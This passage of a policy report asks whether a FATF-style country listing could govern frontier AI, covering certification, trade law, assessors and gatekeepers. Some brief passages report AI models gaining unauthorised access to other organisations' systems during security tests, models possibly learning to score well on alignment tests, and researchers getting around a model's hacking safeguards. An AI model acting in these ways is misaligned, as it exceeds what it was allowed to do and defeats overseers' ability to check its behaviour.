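The IAIO would then have a conflict of interest, because it would have to certify a country whose companies it monitored itself. Trager and colleagues put the two jobs in separate branches of the organization, but refusing the certificate might still mean admitting that its own monitoring had failed. If countries paid fees for the service, the IAIO would also have a financial reason to keep them as clients. An outside body could review these cases, though that would reduce the savings.

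### Certifying the good or naming the bad

The FATF currently lists 21 jurisdictions and leaves about nine-tenths of its network unlisted. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would instead treat every country as unacceptable until it was certified. If 15 countries founded it, more than 185 jurisdictions would start without a certificate. At ten certifications a year, certifying them all would take nearly 19 years.

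Most of those countries have no frontier developer and would lose few exports, but they might lose access to chips and models, some only because they were still waiting for a review. The founders could avoid this by offering temporary certificates to countries with little AI industry, or by applying the export ban only after a country had refused or failed a review.

The FATF can also vary its pressure, which a simple certificate can't do. It lets banks and governments decide how to respond to a grey listing. Its measures against North Korea come closest to a market ban. According to FIN-FSA, it asks states to end correspondent relationships with the country's banks, close those banks' branches and limit business with its people. An uncertified country could face a similarly severe ban on its AI trade, even if it had only moderate defects and was already fixing them.

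In the model used earlier, a government reforms if *p* × *L* + *S* is greater than *C*. Certification raises *p*, the chance of being penalised for doing nothing, to 1. For a government that expected to lose $500 million from exclusion and thought a listing 60% likely, this would raise the expected loss from $300 million to $500 million. A country with only $100 million in trade and $50 million in standing to lose would still refuse if reform cost $200 million. Certification therefore adds pressure mainly on countries that already have a lot of trade to lose.

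It may also reduce *S*, the loss of standing. Part of the grey list's stigma comes from the other countries on it. At first, most countries would lack an AI certificate, so ministers in a country without one would have little to be ashamed of.

A consensus rule would also have a different effect in the IAIO than in the FATF. Friendly governments seem to have kept Russia off the FATF's lists by withholding consensus. If the IAIO needed consensus to issue a certificate, any one member could block Russia's, whatever its friends wanted. This would prevent allies from shielding a lax country, but it would also let a member exclude a rival whose oversight was good. Letting the assessors' recommendation stand by default, as suggested earlier for listings, would limit both abuses.

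### Whether the bans would be legal

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not treat goods from one member worse than the same goods from another. A ban on AI products from uncertified countries would do exactly that, so it would need an exception. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the bans are compatible with trade law at first sight. They rely on three parts of it:

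- The general exceptions let governments restrict trade in goods and services to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protectionism.
- The security exceptions let a government take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests.
- The agreement on technical barriers to trade allows safety rules and favours those based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

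Under the general exceptions, a ban might still have to pass a "necessity test". Trade judges would weigh how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it and how severely it restricts trade, and ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the importance of preventing serious harm from AI would count strongly in a ban's favour. They expect an effective ban to pass, though the result would depend on its details. If people in the importing country could download the banned model, for example, the government would struggle to show that the ban contributed much to safety.

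A WTO dispute about shrimp suggests a more specific problem. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it refused even shrimp caught with turtle-safe equipment if they came from uncertified countries. The United States made its system more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised version.

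An AI ban based only on the country of origin would have the same weakness, since it would exclude careful developers whose governments are lax. Letting these developers qualify through a separate inspection would address this, but it would also weaken the pressure on their governments, because the best companies could keep their foreign customers without asking for better laws at home.

The security exception may offer less protection than its wording suggests. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether Russia's restrictions were taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Restrictions on a friendly country that regulates AI poorly would not obviously qualify.

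Trade law is unlikely to stop determined governments. Since December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses a dispute can often block the ruling by appealing. Governments may worry more about retaliation, such as a tariff on their cars or a ban on their AI products.

### What other early proposals take from the FATF

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the FATF as a model for part of an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper places FATF-style monitoring between that of the Paris climate agreement, under which countries mostly report on themselves, and that of the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. The FATF's reviews are more intrusive than self-reporting but easier for governments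 to accept than inspections of their data centres.

Ho and colleagues say that many states outside the FATF adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interests. For the countries on the FATF's first blacklist, those interests included avoiding sanctions. Ho and colleagues list other incentives for AI, including access to computing resources and import limits on AI from uncertified countries. They express more doubt than the IAIO proposal does about how well the whole arrangement would work. They warn that international standards usually take a long time to write, and that a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

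The two papers share three authors, Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie, so they should not count as two independent endorsements of the FATF.

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, comes closest to copying the grey list. The forum would operate under the G20, without a treaty. Members would agree on rules, national regulators would apply them, and other members would review the regulators. A country that did badly in its review would suffer "business withdrawals or chilled investment" as companies reacted to its higher risk. The memo compares this to the effect of Pakistan's grey listing on foreign investment.

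Pakistan's case is weak evidence for this idea because its economy had many other troubles at the time. A more basic problem with applying the mechanism to AI is that, without the fines that banks fear, an AI company might treat a poor rating as a useful sign that a country has few rules and build its next data centre there.

Unlike the FATF, the forum would give companies votes. Governments would have twice as many votes in total as companies. Each government's votes would be roughly proportional to the number of large AI developers it hosted, with a minimum of one. Those developers would vote too, so the United States would have great influence over the rules its own regulators had to meet. SCSP proposes including China because it might otherwise organise a rival group with different rules.

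*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check any customer who buys enough compute to train a frontier model. The scheme is modelled on the customer checks that banks carry out under the FATF's standards. The company would confirm who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, ask what the compute is for, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

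Egan and Heim's scheme adapts a banking model that includes the FATF's standards on customer checks. Possible warning signs would include a customer being based in a country on the FATF's black list, or a match with American sanctions lists. Egan and Heim also suggest that governments eventually create an intergovernmental body for compute, similar to the FATF, to share information about risks and align their rules.

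The FATF black list would be simple to use, but it has little to do with AI. Iran is on it partly because of its laws on terrorist financing. The list would not identify a country with well-run banks but no AI regulator, so Egan and Heim's proposed compute body would have to assess countries itself.

Egan and Heim draw a warning from American banking. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but it also led customers to evade the rules by splitting large cash payments into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer might do the same with compute. If training a model at the reporting threshold cost $50 million, the developer could spend $10 million at each of five cloud companies, and each would see a customer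 at a fifth of the threshold. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information to detect this. They also note that developers prefer large clusters of connected chips, which makes splitting less attractive.

The early proposals thus copy quite different parts of the FATF's system.

| Proposal | What it takes from the FATF's system | What makes a country or customer comply |
|---|---|---|
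| Trager and colleagues | Country reviews that look at results as well as laws | Bans on AI imports and exports |
| Ho and colleagues | Standards, help with reform and moderately intrusive monitoring | Possibly access to AI and compute, or import limits |
| SCSP | Peer review without a treaty | Investors and companies staying away |
| Egan and Heim | Customer checks, the black list as a warning sign and an international body | Cloud companies refusing service, with penalties for companies that don't check |

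### Offshore finance as a warning

Brian Nussbaum, a security researcher and former intelligence analyst, draws the opposite lesson from financial crime. In *Offshore* (2023), he argues that decades of effort have not stopped people from moving dirty money through lax countries, and that AI will be at least as hard to control. Money and software both cross borders almost instantly, and investigating a single case may require several countries to cooperate.

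He imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, although the firm's own country forbids such sales. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm and buys training data from a country with weak privacy laws. It runs the model in a rented data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. No single government can see the whole operation, and each may find that the part on its territory is legal.

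Nussbaum supports this with the example of shipping. Many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. He reasons that if owners can do this with something as large and easy to track as a ship, AI developers should find it even easier.

Shipping also suggests how Trager and colleagues might answer him. A ship registered in Liberia still has to enter foreign ports, where inspectors can detain it if it is unsafe. European and Canadian port authorities publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often they detain each flag's ships. Liberia has been on the white list for years, so a country can sell easy registration and still keep its ships fairly safe when foreign ports detain unsafe ones. The IAIO's import ban would apply the same idea to AI by excluding any product whose supply chain included a country without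 a certificate. Adding a company in a lax country would then make the product harder to sell.

An import ban works well for products sold openly to hospitals, banks or car makers. It works much less well for Nussbaum's own example, because a party that secretly buys disinformation won't declare the import. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban could still reduce the number of respectable companies willing to build in a lax country, but it would probably affect determined criminals least.

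The FATF's record with offshore centres is also somewhat better than Nussbaum suggests. In the experiment with fictitious consultants, sellers of shell companies complied better in tax havens than in rich countries. Nussbaum himself notes that American states such as Delaware and South Dakota compete for much of the same business.

His remedies resemble those used against money laundering. Governments would set up international task forces, require large technology companies to help enforce the rules, and rely on campaigners, journalists and whistleblowers to expose abuses. He expects these measures to help but warns that they may not work very well.

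### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that people who proposed institutional models for AI had seldom examined in detail whether those models fit. Some later work has examined this more closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits Lennart Heim (a co-author of the IAIO and customer-check proposals) and others with suggesting the FATF as a way to coordinate oversight of compute without a treaty. But it notes that the comparison is limited because financial rules work through banks, while a developer that owns its chips needs no intermediary.

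The newer proposal with the closest personal link to the FATF comes from Shlomit Wagman, who chaired its risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world.

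Wagman wants governments to agree first on broad norms and then on criteria that measure real-world results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Panels of public and private experts would assess companies and states, whereas the IAIO would certify only states. Good performers would gain trust and access to markets, and the rest would face rising costs. She considers a US-China understanding essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to apply the pressure. She leaves open who would impose the costs, which is the hardest part of the FATF model to copy. Her claim that the FATF changed behaviour at scale is well supported for countries' laws but much less so for money laundering itself.

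Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to a meeting that June between G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body led by the United States and working closely with other democracies. The commentary welcomes the idea but argues that governments and civil society must take part and that the standards must be enforceable. It says the FATF enforces its standards through blacklisting, but this is overstated, since the United States has received poor grades on company ownership without being put on either list. The proposal borrows only the FATF's enforcement, because its standards would apply to companies' conduct, such as how they treat competitors, rather than to countries' oversight.

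Other recent proposals use different models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international agency like the IAEA with a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wagman's objection to the nuclear comparison has less force here, because training a frontier model still takes specialised chips in large data centres that inspectors could visit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty with audits and the power to pause development. According to the paper, the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

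Under a plan that the trade publication PYMNTS described in 2026, a coalition would instead supervise access to the most powerful models and exclude China. PYMNTS compared the coalition to a NATO for AI. Such a group could agree on rules faster than the G20, but it would treat China as an adversary however well China regulated its developers, so China would gain nothing by meeting the group's standard.

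### What governments have adopted

No government is known to have tied AI trade to an international rating of how well countries oversee the technology. Several governments have adopted other parts of these proposals, though not necessarily because of them.

The European Union's AI Act bars AI systems that break its rules from the EU market, a restriction that Scholefield and colleagues compare to the IAIO's trade limits. But the EU judges the system and its provider, not the country they come from. A developer in a lax country can therefore sell in Europe if it complies with the Act, and being based in a strict country doesn't guarantee access. This avoids the problem in the shrimp case, but it puts less pressure on the lax country's government. Dubai's financial free zone likewise has a certification framework for autonomous systems that process personal data (*Mapping General-Purpose AI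 Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to combat hacking. The 2023 US cybersecurity strategy listed this as still to be done. Egan and Heim suggested building on the order with stricter checks for customers who buy enough compute to train a frontier model.

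The United States has also limited AI exports by country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups, with few limits on chips for close allies, caps for most others and near-bans for adversaries such as China. The rule grouped countries by their alliances and the risk that chips would reach China, not by how well they regulated AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, most of which had not yet taken effect.

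In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to shut off international access to its most powerful new models, PYMNTS reported. Access returned on 1 July. The episode showed how quickly the United States can cut off foreign users, but it put no useful pressure on foreign regulators, because they could not have restored the service by reforming their AI laws.

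## Whether AI has a common standard and a trusted assessor

An AI list would need a standard that enough governments accept and an assessor whose grades they trust, and at the end of 2026 it would have neither. Most national rules for general-purpose AI are voluntary, the main international code relies on companies to report on themselves, and specialists with unusual access to a single developer still struggle to judge its risks. A much narrower standard, limited to a few duties that assessors can check from documents and cases, could be ready sooner.

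### The national rules an assessor would find

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* best shows what an assessor would have to grade. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. It identifies 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 85 of them, or 22%, were binding law in force by the end of July 2026.

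| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Binding duty on developers to test models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Yes |
| Brazil | 18 | No |
| United Kingdom | 12 | No |
| South Korea | 8 | Yes |
| Australia, Canada, India, Peru, Singapore, Taiwan and a free zone in Dubai | 21 in total | No |
| Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Switzerland and the UAE's national government | None of their own | Only in France and Germany, through EU law |

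Much of the binding law has little to do with how companies build models. All 12 British provisions are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Brazil's binding rules cover matters such as AI in the courts and synthetic election material. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 90 allow organisations to test themselves, and most don't specify what result counts as a failure.

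Governments also disagree about which models need special rules. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and applies its strictest category only if the model also meets two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would normally fall under the EU's stricter rules but not South Korea's. The other 15 jurisdictions that define the technology do so in words, describing it or naming the kind of content it produces.

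The FATF's practice of counting only laws in force would give odd results for AI. Japan would get no credit because none of its 25 provisions is binding, while Peru would get some for a criminal statute. Yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Assessors would need to conduct interviews as well as read legal texts to find out whether companies follow such guidance.

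A country with no rules may pose little danger. South Africa had no provisions in any of the four areas, but nobody trains a frontier model there. A fair assessor would mark the developers' duties as not applicable and reassess the country if a company planned a large data centre there. Otherwise the list would include many countries that have nothing to oversee.

The EU, the United States and China, which matter most, take different approaches. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to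 release information about the framework. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of the testing is aimed at prohibited content.

An assessor could check compliance with the EU's duties because they are set out in a published law. An assessor would have little to check in the American framework until the government publishes it. In China, a company could pass every content test with a model that is good at hacking power grids.

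### International codes and the Manchester Compact

The closest thing to a shared standard is the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 governments adopted in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a system for companies to report how they follow the code. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations.

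A simpler version followed in May 2026, and OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. They included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, although CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reported that both had pledged to take part in the first round.

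The reports differ greatly from a mutual evaluation because companies write them about themselves and describe their own practices, not their regulator's work. As CADE notes, the OECD stresses that taking part is not an endorsement or certification. An assessor could still use the reports as evidence by asking a country's regulator whether it had read those from its developers and checked any of the claims.

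The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, a binding treaty on AI in general, opened for signature in September 2024. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping had negotiated or signed it, but none of them took on a duty specific to general-purpose models by doing so.

Technical expertise is more promising. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. In 2024 some of these formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members work on how to test models and could lend staff to an assessment team, much as governments lend experts to the FATF, but they don't grade one another's governments.

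*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write standards with the institutes' help. Eleven like-minded signatories of a 2024 declaration in Seoul, including the United States and the EU, could move quickly but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A group built around the United States and China would be slower but somewhat more legitimate. A worldwide group would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and lack expertise. The FATF began with a like-minded group. That route is harder for AI while the American government prefers a voluntary framework, because few of the leading developers are based in the other ten signatories.

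Britain is trying the wider route. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
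- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Incident reporting and independent checks could become duties that an assessor grades, but the last aim is too vague to grade. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may be more precise. The announcement includes no plan to rate countries.

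Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so Britain would be promoting duties it doesn't yet impose. The United States was in a stronger position when it pushed for the FATF because its own banks already faced strict anti-money-laundering laws.

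If the Compact led to any system of checks on governments, that system would be new. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed international efforts in *Global Governance of AI* and found no existing initiative on compliance mechanisms.

### Whether an assessor could grade results

A country's oversight works if its regulator notices when a developer's safety measures are inadequate and makes the developer fix them. To grade that oversight, an assessor has to judge whether the measures were adequate. Two recent attempts to assess Anthropic show how difficult this is, even for specialists looking at one company.

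Both came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out such aims. The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

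Anthropic gave METR much better access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company shared a private version of its risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

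More access did not settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

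An assessor of countries would face the same secrecy at several companies at once, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become a major target for spies. They suggest publishing the ratings, giving confidential findings to the developer and classifying details of dangerous abilities. The FATF, by contrast, can publish its assessors' reasons at length, which makes its grades easier for banks and rival governments to believe.

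The science is also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also sees "significant limitations" in the safety methods themselves.

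The FATF, however, has managed without a good measure of money laundering by grading what officials do. An AI assessor could likewise check whether a regulator demanded evidence, questioned weak claims and followed up, without deciding whether the model was safe. Nguyen and colleagues similarly advise that a domestic body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result that will soon be out of date.

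This is workable, but an active regulator can still be wrong. A grade that is too generous on money laundering lets some extra criminal money through until the next evaluation. But if a diligent regulator mistakenly approves an AI model, that one model could do most of the harm before anyone revises the grade.

Other governments would also have to trust the assessor. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal for an American standards body, funded by industry and modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let such a body set international standards, and recommend reserving seats on it for them. Governments would probably accept teams of officials from several countries more readily, as in the FATF. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the mapping have a body that could supply experts,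 but many of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

### A minimum that assessors could grade sooner

The FATF published its first list 11 years after its founding and adopted separate grades for effectiveness 13 years after that. An AI body founded in 2027 on the same timetable would publish its first list in 2038 and adopt effectiveness grades in 2051.

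An AI body could move faster than the FATF did, because it could copy the FATF's procedures instead of inventing them. The FATF also spent much of the 1990s evaluating its own members before it turned to outsiders. But copying procedures would not settle what counts as adequate control of a frontier model. Agreement on that might take a long time, so the body would do better to begin with a few duties that leave written records and matter under almost any theory of AI risk.

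A common standard could cover incident reporting, licences for large training runs and outside tests before release. For each, assessors could give a country up to four points for its law and then check separately whether officials use it.

| Duty | One point for each element that is binding and in force | Check on results |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | A named authority, a defined trigger, a deadline, a penalty for not reporting | Take incidents known from other sources and count how many developers reported on time |
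| License large training runs | A compute threshold, an application before training, a power to refuse, a penalty for training without a licence | List large models from public estimates and ask for the licence file on each |
| Test models before release | An independent tester, guaranteed access, results sent to the regulator, a power to delay release | Choose several recent releases and read the test reports and the decisions that followed |

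*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sets out the four elements of incident reporting and treats a duty as unenforceable if any of them is missing. Even the EU would get only three points for its duty on developers of the riskiest models. The law names the authority, defines a serious incident and provides for fines, but it requires a report "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline. France and Germany would get the same score, and the other 17 jurisdictions would get zero because none has a binding duty on developers in force. South Korea was consulting over the summer on a rule that might raise its score.

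California would do better than any of them. Its 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and allows fines if they don't. Assessors would have to decide how much credit to give the United States for a state law. Giving none would be misleading, because most leading American developers are based in California.

Suppose assessors checking a country's results learn of eight serious incidents involving its developers. Their sources are journalists, foreign regulators and public databases. The country's regulator received reports on six of the incidents, five of them on time. The country scores five out of eight, and the assessors can ask what the regulator did about the other three.

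This check misses incidents that nobody outside the company knows about, and sometimes the company doesn't know either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth dated from January, but staff found it only in August, while gathering records for METR, in a set that the first search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

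A country with few reports may therefore have careful developers or developers who don't look for incidents. Assessors should give no credit for a low count, and should ask how companies search for incidents and how soon they report the ones they find. They should also check that the country doesn't discourage honest reporting. India has planned its national AI incident database so that reporting carries no threat of a penalty. A country can follow that approach and still earn the fourth point by punishing companies that hide incidents.

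Licensing would be easier to check, because a large training run needs a lot of specialised hardware and often leads to a product that outsiders can examine. If public estimates suggested that companies in a country had trained five models above the threshold, and the regulator had files for only four, the regulator would have to explain the fifth. The EU would currently get one point, for its threshold. A developer must notify the Commission about a model that crosses it, but doesn't need permission to train one.

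A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Assessors could look for training runs clustered there, as Nershi did with cryptocurrency trades, but a country with three large runs a year would have too few to reveal a pattern. The body would also have to revise the threshold regularly, since developers learn to get more from the same compute.

Outside testing shows why the legal score needs to stay separate from the results. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but it has no statutory mandate, and companies choose which models to submit. Britain would therefore get no points for its law but might still do well when assessors read the test reports. Another country could earn full marks by putting the four elements into a statute, even if it never delayed a release.

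A low score on both measures would be good evidence that a country's oversight is weak, but a high score would be much weaker evidence that it is good, because a regulator can process every report and licence on time and still misjudge a dangerous model. The minimum therefore suits a list of poor performers better than the certificates proposed for the International AI Organization, which would be meant to show trading partners that a country's oversight was adequate.

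The body couldn't start listing countries straight away, because nearly all of them would fail. A list that named 17 of the 20 jurisdictions for having no reporting duty would carry little stigma and do little to distinguish between them. If governments agreed on the minimum in 2027 and had two years to pass laws, assessors could begin their visits in 2029. The FATF now takes about two years to go from a visit to a listing, so at that pace the first names would appear around 2031. The body could list countries that had passed no law a year sooner by skipping their observation period, since assessors could confirm the absence of a law from the statute book alone.

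## Who could cut off a listed country in AI, and what would leak through

Even if governments agreed on a standard and trusted the assessors, a poor grade would put little pressure on a country unless somebody could refuse it something it needs. Several gatekeepers in AI could do so, some within hours, but they mostly lack a motive because none of them faces a fine for serving a country that oversees AI poorly. A country they cut off could also replace part of what it lost.

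| Gatekeeper | What it could withhold | How fast | What it is legally liable for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Access to models that run on their own computers | Hours | Breaking an export order |
| Chip makers | New chips, repairs and software updates | Weeks or months | Selling to a buyer or country that export controls rule out |
| Cloud providers | Rented compute | Days | Some uses of controlled chips, and some illegal content |
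| Lenders and investors | Money for new data centres | Days, for loans not yet signed | Breaking sanctions or money laundering rules |
| Insurers | Cover for buildings, equipment and legal claims | Usually at the yearly renewal | Breaking sanctions |

### Model developers

Anthropic's withdrawal of its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 shows how quickly a developer can cut off its customers. The US export control order to stop all foreign nationals from using the models reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

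Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By 1 July Fable 5 was widely available again. Mythos 5 returned only to a group of US-based organisations approved by the government, so its foreign customers were still cut off.

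The developer of a closed model can cut off a listed country because it runs the model on computers it controls and can refuse any user's next request. It could block the country's internet addresses and payment cards. A hospital or bank there would probably lose service that day, but a small group of hackers could get around the block by buying access through a reseller abroad.

The June order is much weaker evidence of what a developer would do without an order. Anthropic complied because the law required it to, but objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. A poor rating from an international body would not legally stop a developer from selling to the listed country, and a developer that withdrew would lose its customers there to a competitor. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns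 that American limits on frontier models could help Chinese companies win foreign sales.

Developers sometimes refuse to serve whole countries without a government order. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. But both were reacting to rivalry between the United States and China, and a friendly country with weak AI laws would be a very different case.

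### Chip makers

US export controls give chip makers the kind of motive that banks have. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to twice the value of the sale, and people who break them deliberately can go to prison. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. There are also far fewer chip makers than banks. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips on the market, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them.

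In November 2026 the US government used these controls to create the closest thing yet to a country list for AI. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The bureau considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with Chinese companies. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Chips for American-owned companies don't need the licence if the exporter reports the sale.

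A second part of the rule applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that rents significant compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

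The bureau also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. These measures resemble the FATF's countermeasures, except that one government both chooses the targets and imposes the penalties.

The rule is meant to stop companies from renting chips abroad that they couldn't have shipped home, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It doesn't address how well a country oversees AI, so Malaysia could satisfy the bureau by keeping Chinese companies out of its data centres, even if it never required anyone to test a model. An AI body could use the rule only if the United States agreed to count poor oversight as a reason for requiring a licence.

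American policy on chips has also changed too often to be a dependable reward for reform. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Biden administration's rule that sorted countries into three groups, covered the parameters of some closed models as well as chips. The Trump administration dropped it within months and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell certain chips to China itself by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A finance minister who spent two years on reforms to secure chips could see the conditions change before he finished.

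### Cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers serve as intermediaries for AI regulation, much as banks do for money laundering rules. Besides making the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed, providers would verify some of what large customers do and refuse service to those that break the rules. Providers already have much of the necessary information because they bill by chip type and hours used.

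Providers could recognise a large training run but not judge whether it was safe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. A provider would need access to a developer's code and data to find out whether the developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities. A country list would suit providers in this respect, since a customer's country is much easier to check than the quality of its safety work.

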